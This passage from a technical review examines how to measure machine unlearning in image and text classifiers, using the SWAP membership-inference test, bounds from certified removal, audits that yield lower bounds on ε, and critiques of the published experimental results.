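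When the sets are exchanged, D, E and F become the forget set. The attack flags only A among the unseen examples, a share of 1/3. It flags E and F but not D among the forgotten examples under every method, because D starts at 0.1 and even the worse method raises it only to 0.3. Subtracting the unseen share from the forgotten share gives the signed gaps.

| Method | Gap with A, B, C forgotten | Gap with D, E, F forgotten | SWAP advantage |
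|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 |
| Better method | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Worse method | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 |

The three advantages rank the methods correctly, and any other division of the six examples would give the same numbers. In a SWAP test each example is forgotten once and unseen once. If the attack gives the same answer for an example both times, the two answers cancel. Each example whose answer changes adds 1/3 to the sum of the gaps, or 1/6 after halving. Only B's answer changes under the better method, while the answers for both B and C change under the worse one.

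The division makes no difference here because an example's score rises by the same amount no matter which other examples are forgotten with it. But in a real neural network, the effect of unlearning a photograph may depend on the other photographs in the forget set, so different pairs can give different results.

Tu and colleagues give the Unlearning Quality of the three methods as 1, 5/6 and 2/3. Strictly, these values are for one attack with one cutoff, and taking the supremum over all adversaries gives the two imperfect methods lower scores. An adversary that has memorized the six scores from the retrained model can check, when the oracle returns A, whether the model's score for A is still 0.7 or has risen. It answers correctly every time against both the better and the worse method, so its advantage is 1 and both methods have a Q of 0. Against retraining, the same adversary never sees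 a raised score, so it gives the same answer in every play and its advantage is 0.

The cutoff also has to be the same in both halves of the test. Mandal and Gottwald define the advantage of an attack as the largest gap over all cutoffs, which is a common choice when there is only one split. Suppose an evaluator did this separately for each half of a SWAP test on the retrained model. With A, B and C forgotten, a cutoff of 0.3 flags all three of them and two of the three unseen examples, a gap of +1/3. With D, E and F forgotten, the original cutoff of 0.5 already gives +1/3. Retraining then gets an advantage of 1/3 instead of 0, because both gaps are positive. The evaluator used the true labels to choose each cutoff, which tells the adversary which split it is facing and breaks the rules of the game.

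### Subtracting the retrained model's score

An evaluator might keep a single split and use a baseline to correct for the attack's bias. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator fits an attack on the retrained model, with the retain set as members and the test set as non-members, then applies the same attack to each unlearned model. The score is the difference between the attack's accuracy on the unlearned model and its accuracy on the retrained one.

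In the toy case, as the first section showed, this baseline exposes both flawed methods when the forget set is A, B and C, but neither when it is D, E and F. The leak is still there in the second case, since the scores of D, E and F have all gone up. But E and F were already above the cutoff and D started too far below to cross it, so none of the attack's answers change. B and C would reveal the leak, but both are in the test set. A baseline can correct for answers the attack gets right by luck, but it can't add evidence from examples outside the forget set.

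This failure comes from relying on one split, although Tu and colleagues attribute it to subtracting a baseline. If the evaluator subtracts the baseline on both splits and averages, the excess accuracy is 1/12 for the better method and 1/6 for the worse one. A change in accuracy is half the corresponding change in advantage, so doubling these figures gives 1/6 and 1/3, the same as the SWAP test. The retrained model's accuracy averages exactly one half over the two splits, so an evaluator who swaps the sets no longer needs the baseline correction.

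The single split also doesn't save much work. It needs one ordinary training, one unlearning and one retraining, while the SWAP test needs two ordinary trainings and two unlearnings. If unlearning takes little compute, the two tests require about the same amount. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* raises a different objection to the baseline, which is that an evaluation that depends on a retrained model defeats the purpose of unlearning, namely to avoid retraining. Much of that objection also applies to the SWAP test, because the evaluator has to train two models from scratch.

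### Two random splits and a lookup table

Tu and colleagues prove that drawing two splits at random and averaging the signed gaps over them doesn't fix the problem with using only one split. For almost any two random splits, some efficient adversary has an advantage of 1 against every unlearning method, including retraining.

Call the splits s₁ = (R₁, F₁, T₁) and s₂ = (R₂, F₂, T₂). The adversary carries a table, written in advance, with an entry for each example that has the same role in both splits:

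$$\text{table}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in both } T_1 \text{ and } T_2 \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is in both } F_1 \text{ and } F_2 \\ \text{no entry} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adversary calls the oracle until it receives an example with an entry, then answers with that entry without ever looking at the model. The answer is always 1 if the oracle draws from a test set and always 0 if it draws from a forget set, because a forget set can't contain an example that is in both test sets. The adversary is therefore right in every play on either split.

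The proof requires only the mild condition that shared examples are not so rare that the adversary could wait too long for one. With 1,100 photographs, two random forget sets of 100 share about nine, and so do two random test sets. The adversary needs about a dozen calls on average, and fewer than one pair of splits in 10,000 would leave it with no shared photographs to wait for.

Limiting the adversary to one oracle call would not help much. A photograph in the first forget set and the second retain set is also safe to list as "forget", because the oracle never returns it on the second split. The table is unreliable only for photographs that are in the forget set on one split and the test set on the other. These are about 9% of the photographs, so the adversary's advantage in the one-call version is about 0.91. Adding more random splits reduces this advantage only slowly. Without examining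 a model, an adversary whose table lists each photograph's more frequent role would still have an advantage of about 0.19 over 100 random splits and about 0.06 over 1,000.

Tu and colleagues accept that an actual attacker would not have the evaluator's list of splits. But they worry that an attack that learns from data could come to resemble such a table if evaluators judge it on only a few splits. This danger seems small for an attack trained on separate data, and larger for one tuned on the same splits later used to score it.

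Swapping makes the table useless because the forget set and the test set exchange all their photographs. No example has the same role in both splits, so the table has no entries and the adversary would keep calling the oracle forever. Any other adversary that ignores the model also fails, because its answer for a given set of photographs is added once and subtracted once. To gain an advantage in a SWAP test, an adversary has to find a difference between the model that unlearned F and the model that unlearned T.

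## Advantage and the guarantee of certified removal

Approximate methods can't guarantee zero advantage as retraining does, but some come with a proof that their results are close to those of retraining. This proof usually takes the form of certified removal, which limits the adversary's advantage. An adversary that exceeds this limit shows that a claimed certificate is false.

### What a certificate promises

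Certified removal requires an unlearning algorithm to produce each kind of model about as often as retraining does. Tu and colleagues use the definition that Chuan Guo and three co-authors published in 2020. Take any set W of possible models, and any retain set R and forget set F with no examples in common. The unlearning algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if

$$\Pr[\mathrm{UL}(\mathrm{LR}(R \cup F), F) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{LR}(R) \in W] + \delta$$

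$$\Pr[\mathrm{LR}(R) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{UL}(\mathrm{LR}(R \cup F), F) \in W] + \delta$$

Suppose 20% of retraining runs give a model that is more than 90% confident about a certain photograph. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearning runs must give such a model. δ allows for rare failures. With δ = 0.00001, the algorithm could fail to remove any of the forget set's influence once in 100,000 runs and still satisfy the guarantee.

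The inequalities in certified removal must hold for every forget set, while the game averages over random ones. A certificate therefore also protects an outlier whose incomplete removal would not show up in the average.

The definition of certified removal comes from differential privacy, which compares two training runs instead of comparing unlearning with retraining. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any set of models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. A model trained this way satisfies certified removal for any single example without any unlearning, because the example never had much influence on it. The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. With δ = 0, removing each of 100 photographs can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε, so removing all of them is only guaranteed to change the probabilities by at most a factor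 of e^(100ε).

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* surveys proofs of certified removal, most of which require a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a neural network has many separate valleys, and only a handful of recent methods have a proof that covers such losses.

### A limit on the advantage

Tu and colleagues prove that if an algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified, every adversary in their game satisfies

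$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL}) \le 2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right)$$

This holds even for adversaries with unlimited computing time. The proof starts from the other contest, in which a guesser has to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, treat certification in general as a limit on how well anyone can do in this contest. The guesser can raise a false alarm by calling a retrained model unlearned, or miss an unlearned model by calling it retrained. Someone who always answers "retrained" raises no false alarms but misses every unlearned model. An (ε, δ) certificate sets a minimum rate of misses for each rate of false alarms:

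$$\text{misses} \ge \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \delta - e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{false alarms},\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \text{false alarms})\right\}$$

The two rates have their smallest possible sum when both equal (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1). The guesser's advantage is 1 minus this sum, so it can't exceed

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

An adversary in the unlearning game can serve as the guesser if someone supplies it with an oracle. The proof does this twice:

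1. Let the oracle draw from the forget set, and replace the unlearned model with a retrained one. The adversary's probability of answering 1 changes by at most τ, since a larger change would beat the limit on guessers.
2. Let the oracle draw from the test set, and make the same replacement. Again the probability changes by at most τ.

Zero grounding means that, against retraining, the adversary answers 1 at the same average rate for both oracles. Against the unlearned model, each rate can change by at most τ, so the two rates differ by at most 2τ. If ε = 0.3 and δ = 0, τ is about 0.149. An adversary that answers 1 half the time against retraining would then answer 1 between 35.1% and 64.9% of the time for each oracle, so the gap is at most 0.298.

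The limit grows quickly with ε. With δ = 0 it takes these values:

| ε | Largest possible advantage | Lowest possible Unlearning Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 0.298 | 0.702 |
| 0.8 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 1.1 | 1.001 | none |

An advantage can never exceed 1, so the bound in the last row excludes nothing. The formula reaches 1 when e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Above that value, the theorem is true but doesn't limit the advantage. Tu and colleagues used ε of 50 and more in the experiments they ran to confirm it.

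### The best possible SWAP advantage

A tighter limit follows from the exact best score on a SWAP test. The derivation below is not from Tu and colleagues, but it uses only their definitions.

Fix a pair of mirrored splits. Let M_F be the distribution of models that results from training on R ∪ F and unlearning F, and let M_T be the distribution that results from training on R ∪ T and unlearning T. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of models:

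$$\mathrm{TV}(M_F, M_T) = \sup_{W} \left|M_F(W) - M_T(W)\right|$$

The best possible SWAP advantage equals this distance.

Start with the upper bound. Write p(M_F, T) for the probability that the adversary answers 1 when the model comes from M_F and the oracle draws from T, and likewise for the other combinations. The two signed gaps in the SWAP test add up to

$$\big[p(M_F, F) - p(M_F, T)\big] + \big[p(M_T, T) - p(M_T, F)\big]$$

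Each bracket holds the model fixed and changes the oracle. Regrouping the same four terms gives

$$\big[p(M_F, F) - p(M_T, F)\big] + \big[p(M_T, T) - p(M_F, T)\big]$$

Now each bracket changes only the model and keeps the same oracle. The adversary's answer can therefore differ only because the models differ, so neither bracket can exceed the total variation distance in absolute value. The SWAP test halves the sum of the brackets, so the advantage can't exceed that distance either.

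For the other direction, take an adversary that knows the sets F and T but not which of them the challenger unlearned. Let W be the set of models that are more likely under M_F than under M_T. The adversary plays as follows:

1. It checks whether the model is in W. If so, it concludes that the challenger unlearned F, and otherwise that the challenger unlearned T.
2. It calls the oracle once and looks up whether the example belongs to F or T.
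3. It answers 0 if the example belongs to the set that it thinks the challenger unlearned, and 1 if not.

When the model comes from M_F, this adversary answers 1 with probability 1 − M_F(W) if the oracle draws from F, and M_F(W) if it draws from T, so the signed gap is 1 − 2M_F(W). The same calculation for the mirrored split gives 2M_T(W) − 1. Half the sum of the two gaps is M_T(W) − M_F(W). Its absolute value is the total variation distance between M_T and M_F, because W is the set where they differ most.

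Suppose that training can produce only three versions of a model, X, Y and Z, with these probabilities:

| Version | After retraining | After unlearning F | After unlearning T |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Y | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The adversary concludes that the challenger unlearned F when it sees version X, and T otherwise. Its signed gaps are 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 and 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, so its SWAP advantage is 1/2. This equals the difference between 2/3 and 1/6 in the first row.

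A single oracle call is enough here because the adversary gets its evidence from the model and uses the example only to turn that evidence into an answer. But the adversary needs both lists of examples and has to work out which distribution makes the model more likely, so a realistic adversary may have a much smaller advantage. Over all splits, the advantage can't exceed the average distance between the paired distributions. It may be lower because one adversary must handle every pair without knowing which pair it has been given.

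### Tighter limits

Assume now that the algorithm is certified with δ = 0. Both M_F and M_T are then within a factor e^ε of the same retrained distribution, since both splits have the same retain set. Going from M_F to retraining costs one factor, and going from there to M_T costs another. The two distributions are therefore within a factor e^{2ε} of each other. Putting 2ε in place of ε in the formula for τ gives

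$$\text{SWAP advantage} \le 1 - \frac{2}{e^{2\varepsilon} + 1} = \tanh(\varepsilon)$$

This stays below 1 for every ε. It still treats M_F and M_T as any two distributions within e^{2ε} of each other, and forgets that one retrained distribution M_R lies between them. Keeping M_R in the argument does better. For any set W, and its complement W^c, the certificate gives

$$M_T(W) \ge e^{-\varepsilon} M_R(W), \qquad M_F(W^c) \ge e^{-\varepsilon} M_R(W^c)$$

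The right-hand sides add up to e^{−ε}, and M_F(W^c) is 1 − M_F(W), so

$$M_F(W) - M_T(W) \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$$

The example with three versions shows that this limit is tight. Every probability there is within a factor of 2 of its value under retraining, so ε = ln 2 and the limit is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which the adversary achieves. For the same ε, the formula of Tu and colleagues gives 2/3 and tanh(ε) gives 3/5.

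| ε | tanh(ε) | 1 − e^{−ε} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.291 | 0.259 |
| 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.551 |
| 1.1 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.950 |

These limits hold for every pair of mirrored splits, so they also hold for the full advantage. They make the theorem useful only a little beyond ε = 1.10. At ε = 5, even the tighter limit allows an advantage of 0.993.

Some certificates compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has the same noise added, rather than with an ordinary retrained model. The limits still apply, because they hold for any reference that depends only on the retain set.

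### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

An adversary whose advantage is above the limit refutes the certificate. With a single SWAP pair, this is practical only for small ε, since refuting a claim of ε = 5 would take an adversary that is almost never wrong. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, Anastasia Koloskova and Sanmi Koyejo get around this by hiding many random choices at once. They set aside a pool of data in m batches and repeat the following run:

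1. Choose half of the batches at random. Train on the retain set plus those batches, then unlearn them. The other half plays no part in training.
2. Give the auditor the unlearned model. The auditor labels some batches "unlearned" and an equal number "never used", and abstains on the rest. The total number of labels, r, is fixed in advance.
3. Count the correct labels. Pure guessing gets r/2 right on average.

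With two batches, this is a SWAP pair because the challenger has unlearned either F or T. With six batches there are 20 choices, and with thousands there are too many to enumerate.

The auditor first trains 50 models and runs unlearning on them, with known choices. For each image, it fits one bell curve to the confidence of models that unlearned the image and another to the confidence of models that never trained on it. It then compares how well the two curves fit the confidence of the model under test. When there are only a few batches, the auditor instead fits a curve for every possible choice, which also detects effects that involve several batches.

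Abstaining lets the auditor label only the examples for which it has fairly strong evidence. In one test on 4,500 single images, the final bound on ε rose from 17.5 with 100 labels to 90.1 with 2,000, then fell to 66.6 with 4,000, when the auditor had to label images for which it had little evidence.

Turning correct labels into a bound on ε takes the same step from ε to 2ε as the tanh limit. Whatever batches the challenger chose, the unlearned model is within e^ε of retraining on the retain set, so the models from any two choices are within e^{2ε} of each other. Nothing the auditor computes from the model can widen that gap. If there are N equally likely choices, then after seeing the auditor's labels, the probability of any particular choice is at most

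$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + N - 1}$$

For six batches, N = 20, so an auditor can name the complete choice in at most 5% of runs over the long term when ε = 0, and 28% when ε = 1. A long-term rate above 28% therefore shows that ε is above 1. For partly correct answers, Sarmasarkar and colleagues count how many choices would match a given number of labels. They also allow for lucky runs, so that the reported bound is too high at most 5% of the time.

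### Results on images and text

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited unlearning on CIFAR-100 with a small image classifier that reaches about 55% accuracy. They drew the pool of 4,500 images, a tenth of the training data, either at random or mostly from classes that the retain set lacked.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, random pool | Lower bound on ε, pool from separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 |
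| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 100 | 18 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 |

Model clipping limits the size of the parameters and adds noise at each step before fine-tuning on the retain set. Its bounds stayed near zero for every certificate tried, even at ε = 100,000. Rewind-to-delete, a second certified method, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its bounds were also small.

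The Hessian-based update uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced. Its certificate holds for convex losses, but a neural network's loss is not convex, and the method had the highest bound of all. Multiplying the noise by ten hid the leak, lowering the bound from 142.5 to 0.20, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

The second dataset was the works of Shakespeare, used with a model that predicts the next character. The bounds were much lower on this dataset, from 0.17 for gradient ascent to 16.06 for fine-tuning on the retain set. The paper describes the bounds for uncertified methods as frequently above 50 to 60, which is true of the images but not of the text.

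By the paper's formula, an auditor can reach a bound of 80 on ε by labelling only about 66% of 3,000 images correctly in each run, which is far from total exposure of the forget set. An adversary that judged only the image the oracle returned, and guessed at random wherever the auditor abstained, would have an advantage of about 0.2. The bound on ε looks much more dramatic because it combines weak evidence from thousands of images.

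### Why a low bound is not a certificate

A high bound is evidence of a leak even if the method's designers believed there was none, but a low bound means only that this auditor did not find a leak with this number of runs.

The number of batches limits how high the audit's lower bound on ε can be. For model clipping, the auditor used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs. Even if it had identified every batch correctly in every run, the formula would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2. The audit could therefore have refuted a claim of ε = 1 but not a claim of ε = 100,000.

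This also weakens the contrast between certified and uncertified methods, since the auditor tested the uncertified ones on 4,500 single images, where the ceiling is far higher. For gradient ascent, the bound was as high as 90.1 with single images but at most 1.29 with nine batches of 500. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used the larger batches because, they argue, noise hides the effect of a single image so well that the auditor would do no better than chance. That is plausible, but the certified methods' near-zero bounds should be compared with 1.29, not 90.

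A separate problem with rewind-to-delete is that its proof requires training on the whole dataset at every step. The resulting model was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that could be unlearned.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried an older method that compares two unlearned models and allows for sampling error in the auditor's error rates. With ten runs, that allowance is so wide that the method would return a bound of zero even if the auditor made no mistakes.

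Tests on simple convex problems, where an auditor can inspect the parameters directly, help show how much of the gap comes from weak auditing. With a certified ε of 100, the better of two audits gave a bound of 2.3 for one mechanism and 11.1 for another. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from conservative certificates. On a logistic loss, the audit found nothing, and the distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters before any noise was added was only about 0.003% of what the theory allows. The noise was therefore far larger than necessary, and the true ε may have been much smaller than the certified one.

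The main audit also assumes δ = 0, but both certified methods add Gaussian noise, which can't satisfy any finite ε with δ = 0. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, and if two bell curves have different centres, one is more than e^ε times as high as the other far enough out in the tail. The certificates therefore rely on a positive δ, so even a high bound at δ = 0 would not have refuted them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derived a version for positive δ, but with 4,500 batches and 3,000 labels it gives no useful bound even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

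Pandey and colleagues object to certificates based on ε alone for a related reason. They argue that in models with about as many parameters as training examples, such certificates require far more noise than privacy does. They propose instead a standard based on the trade-off between false alarms and misses when telling apart two bell curves, one shifted from the other. Under that standard, they prove that a single Newton step (a jump towards the new optimum based on the curvature of the loss) followed by Gaussian noise is enough for accurate unlearning. An earlier analysis based on ε had required at least two steps. How strong a certificate looks therefore depends on both how the guarantee is defined and how much the model still reveals.

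## Measuring the advantage in experiments

Nobody can average over every possible split or try every efficient adversary, so any published Unlearning Quality is an estimate. Tu and colleagues make four substitutions to get one:

- A SWAP test on one random split and its mirror image replaces the average over all splits.
- A weak adversary, with its single oracle call, replaces the strong one.
- Three models replace the full range of models that chance could produce. The evaluator trains and unlearns three times on each split and averages the results, which makes six runs of each unlearning method for a SWAP pair.
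- The strongest of several known attacks replaces the supremum over all adversaries.

### The main experiment

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. Tu and colleagues set aside half of the dataset to train shadow models and played the game on the other half, with α = 0.1. If that half holds 25,000 images, the forget and test sets each have about 2,270 and the retain set has about 20,450.

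The classifiers were only 66% accurate. Tu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortage of data, and the same set-up reached 85% when trained on the full dataset. (They say about 30% of the dataset was left for training, but the game's size rules would leave about 45% at α = 0.1.) Models trained on too little data tend to overfit, so these classifiers were probably easier to attack than well-trained ones.

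They compared eight ways of handling the forget set. Retraining and doing nothing are the two extremes. Gradient ascent and SalUn have already come up, and the other four are:

- *Fine-tuning the final layer* continues training on the retain set but changes only the network's last layer.
- *Retraining the final layer* resets that layer and trains it again from scratch.
- *Fisher forgetting* adds noise to the parameters, with less noise where the retain set depends on them most.
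- *SSD*, or selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data.

The experiments used four kinds of attack as the adversary. The first uses shadow models to learn how to recognize members. The second labels an image a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The third compares the model's confidence in the correct label with a cutoff. The fourth uses *modified entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is low only when the model is confident and correct, whereas ordinary entropy is low whenever the model is confident.

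The experiment also varied the privacy of the original training, where a smaller ε means more noise.

| Method | ε = 50 | ε = 150 | ε = 600 | No private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.932 | 0.587 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.939 | 0.574 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.576 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.628 |
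| SalUn | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.689 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.709 |
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.888 |
| Retraining | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| *Accuracy before unlearning* | *0.485* | *0.520* | *0.571* | *0.660* |

Retraining scores close to 1 in every column, as expected from the proof. The scores aren't exactly 1 because the two halves of the test use separately trained models, whose random differences don't fully cancel.

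The most surprising score is the 0.587 for no unlearning, which is high for a model from which nothing was removed. The attacks had an advantage of only 0.413 against it, which means that they were right about 71% of the time. A very simple attack, which answers "member" whenever the model classifies an image correctly, could come close to that. It would have an advantage of 0.34 if the model classified all its training images and 66% of new ones correctly.

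Tu and colleagues reply that the score is high partly because current attacks are not good enough, and that the metric will improve as attacks do. This is true, but it also means that a score depends on the attacks available when it was measured. SSD scored 0.888 against four particular attacks, and a later paper with better ones could report a lower score for the same method.

### Private training and the limit from theory

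Quality falls from left to right in every row except the one for retraining. Tu and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theorem on certified removal. They knew of no certified unlearning algorithm for models like these, so they could not easily test the theorem on one. They used private training instead, which by itself certifies the removal of any single example.

The trend agrees with the theorem but can't test it, because the theorem allows any advantage once ε is above about 1.10, and the smallest ε in the table is 50. Even that guarantee is only for removing one image, and the guarantee for a forget set of more than 2,000 images is weaker still.

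The privately trained models in the last column were ResNet-18s trained for 20 passes over the data, while the others were ResNet-20s trained for 200 passes with a different optimizer. Longer training usually means more memorization, so some of the drop from 0.932 to 0.587 may be due to the shorter training rather than the noise.

Tu and colleagues chose large values of ε because accuracy fell sharply at small ones. For smaller values, they used a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, with a certified unlearning method for linear models. This is their only experiment with ε small enough for the theorem to limit the advantage. The right-hand column is calculated from the theorem.

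| ε | Measured advantage | Largest advantage the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.760 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.583 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.395 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.298 |

The measured advantages are about a hundredth of the maximum the theorem allows. They are also in the expected order, but four unrelated numbers would be in that order by chance one time in 24. Retraining had a measured advantage of 0.002 even though its true value is zero, so the 0.003 measured at ε = 0.3 is probably indistinguishable from zero. The published results compare the unlearned linear model only with retraining, so they don't show how well the attacks worked before any unlearning. A linear model with two classes may have leaked very little even then.

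### Comparison with AUC and the Interclass Confusion test

Tu and colleagues compared Quality with two older scores on the same range of ε. One is 1 minus the AUC of a membership attack. The other comes from the *Interclass Confusion test*, which plants errors in the data and checks whether unlearning removes their effect:

1. Pick two classes, such as cats and dogs, and select half of the images in each at random.
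2. Swap the labels of the selected images, so that these cats are labelled as dogs and the dogs as cats.
3. Train a model on the altered dataset and unlearn the mislabelled images.
4. Measure how often the unlearned model still confuses the two classes on those images. The score is 1 minus this error.

The experiments tested all three scores against two standards: a score should fall as ε rises, and it should rank the methods in the same order at every ε. Both older scores failed. On the Interclass Confusion test, for example, gradient ascent's score rose from 0.925 at ε = 50 to 0.953 at ε = 150.

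These standards favour Quality somewhat. The theorem's minimum for Quality drops as ε rises, but the theorem doesn't require Quality itself, let alone any other score, to drop. Some of the failures are also tiny. On the AUC score, gradient ascent beat Fisher forgetting by 0.476 to 0.475 at ε = 50 and lost by 0.482 to 0.484 at ε = 150. The standard errors are as large as several thousandths, so this reversal may be noise. Another of the paper's examples is wrong. The paper says the no-unlearning baseline beats gradient ascent on the Interclass Confusion test at ε = 50, but it reports 0.749 for the baseline and 0.925 for gradient ascent.

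A better objection to the Interclass Confusion test is that, like the AUC score, it doesn't put retraining at the top of the scale. SSD outscored retraining at all three private settings, with a perfect 1.000 against 0.972 at ε = 150.

However, the Interclass Confusion test is much better at detecting when nothing has been removed, because it is easy to tell when a model has memorized a wrong label. Without private training, a model with no unlearning scores 0.005 on this test and a retrained model scores 0.975, while Quality only ranges from 0.587 to 0.993. But the test measures the removal of deliberately mislabelled images, which may be easier or harder to remove than the ordinary images people ask to have deleted.

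Quality and the AUC score disagree most about SSD. Without private training, SSD has the best Quality of the approximate methods and the worst AUC score, 0.244, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.756. This is hard to reconcile with an advantage of only 0.112. If J is the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates at any cutoff, the area under the ROC curve can't exceed

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + J - \tfrac{1}{2}J^2$$

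An AUC of 0.756 therefore requires a gap of at least 0.30 at some cutoff. An unlucky split probably isn't the explanation, because retraining had an AUC of 0.512. The AUC may have come from a different attack, or the attacks behind Quality may have used cutoffs that suit ordinary models but not models that SSD has altered. If a single cutoff could reach a gap of 0.30 in both halves of the SWAP test, SSD's Quality would be at most 0.70, below Fisher forgetting (0.709) and at best barely above SalUn (0.689). Tu and colleagues take SSD's high Quality as a sign that the metric works, since SSD was the most recent of the leading methods they tried, but the AUC figures make that less convincing.

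### How stable the ranking is

An evaluator mostly wants to know which method is best, and could accept imprecise scores if the ranking stayed the same. Tu and colleagues report that the ranking stays mostly consistent when they change the privacy of training, the amount of data, α, the architecture or the dataset. That is accurate for some of these experiments but overstates the consistency in others.

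The architecture made almost no difference. The methods ranked in the same order on ResNets with 44, 56 and 110 layers: SSD, Fisher forgetting, SalUn, gradient ascent, and then the two final-layer methods, which were nearly tied.

Changing α gave a less tidy picture:

| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.913 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.904 | 0.871 | 0.908 | 0.810 |
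| SalUn | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.637 | 0.757 | 0.684 | 0.631 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.513 | 0.489 | 0.413 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.511 | 0.484 | 0.394 | 0.479 |

At α = 0.4, Fisher forgetting and SalUn both overtake SSD, and at α = 0.67 SalUn is still ahead of Fisher forgetting. The reported spreads at α = 0.4 are about 0.04 to 0.05 for all three methods, so SSD's fall to third place could be due to chance, as could its lead at some of the other values of α.

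Private training also changes the ranking of the methods. Gradient ascent is the second-best approximate method at every private setting but the fourth-best without private training. Doing no unlearning ranks last or ties for last with private training, but it beats both final-layer methods without it. On CIFAR-100, Fisher forgetting drops to fourth with 0.606, behind SalUn and gradient ascent.

Tu and colleagues suggest that model owners could test methods on a small amount of data and extrapolate. The order of the top three (SSD, Fisher forgetting, SalUn) held from a tenth of the data up to all of it, but the scores changed. The score for fine-tuning the final layer rose from 0.131 to 0.634, and the score for gradient ascent rose from 0.124 to 0.656, which took it from last place to fourth. A small experiment might therefore identify the best method, but it would be a poor guide to how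 much of the forgotten data's influence that method leaves at full scale.

The tables for data size and for α also give different results for the same nominal experiment, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1. Fisher forgetting scores 0.791 in one table and 0.904 in the other, and retraining the final layer scores 0.634 and 0.513. These gaps are larger than the reported spreads, so something other than the listed settings must have differed, such as the splits or the tuning of the methods.

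### Sampling error

Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error. The definition of advantage averages over all splits, but one split contains only some of the examples that could have been in the forget set or the test set. Suppose each set has 1,000 examples and the attack answers 1 for about half of them. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

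$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

On a single split, chance alone would produce an advantage of about 0.02. An evaluator would need 20,000 examples in each set for an advantage of 0.01 to be two standard errors above zero.

The SWAP test does better than this. If the two halves had independent errors, averaging them would reduce the standard error to about 0.016. But both halves use the same examples, and any example that gets the same answer from both models cancels out. Suppose that chance alone changes the answer for a share c of the examples, with each change equally likely in either direction and independent of the others. With n examples in each set, the standard error of the SWAP advantage is

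$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{2n}}$$

With n = 1,000 and c = 0.5, this is the same 0.016. If only a tenth of the answers change, it is 0.007. This probably explains why retraining's measured advantage was only 0.002 to 0.007 in the main experiment.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Tu and colleagues checked whether swapping reduces variation in practice. For each of four sets of random seeds, they estimated Quality once from a SWAP pair and once from two unrelated splits. The standard deviation for fine-tuning the final layer was 0.015 with swapping and 0.029 without, and the other three methods showed the same pattern. Four sets of seeds are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but the direction is as expected from the cancellation.

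Using more examples doesn't reduce the error from randomness in training and unlearning, because one run of gradient ascent may remove much more than another, and the difference affects the whole forget set at once. This randomness seems to be a larger source of error here than sampling. With about 2,270 images in each set, sampling error in a SWAP test should be 0.01 at most, but the spread in the table for α is 0.105 for gradient ascent at α = 0.1.

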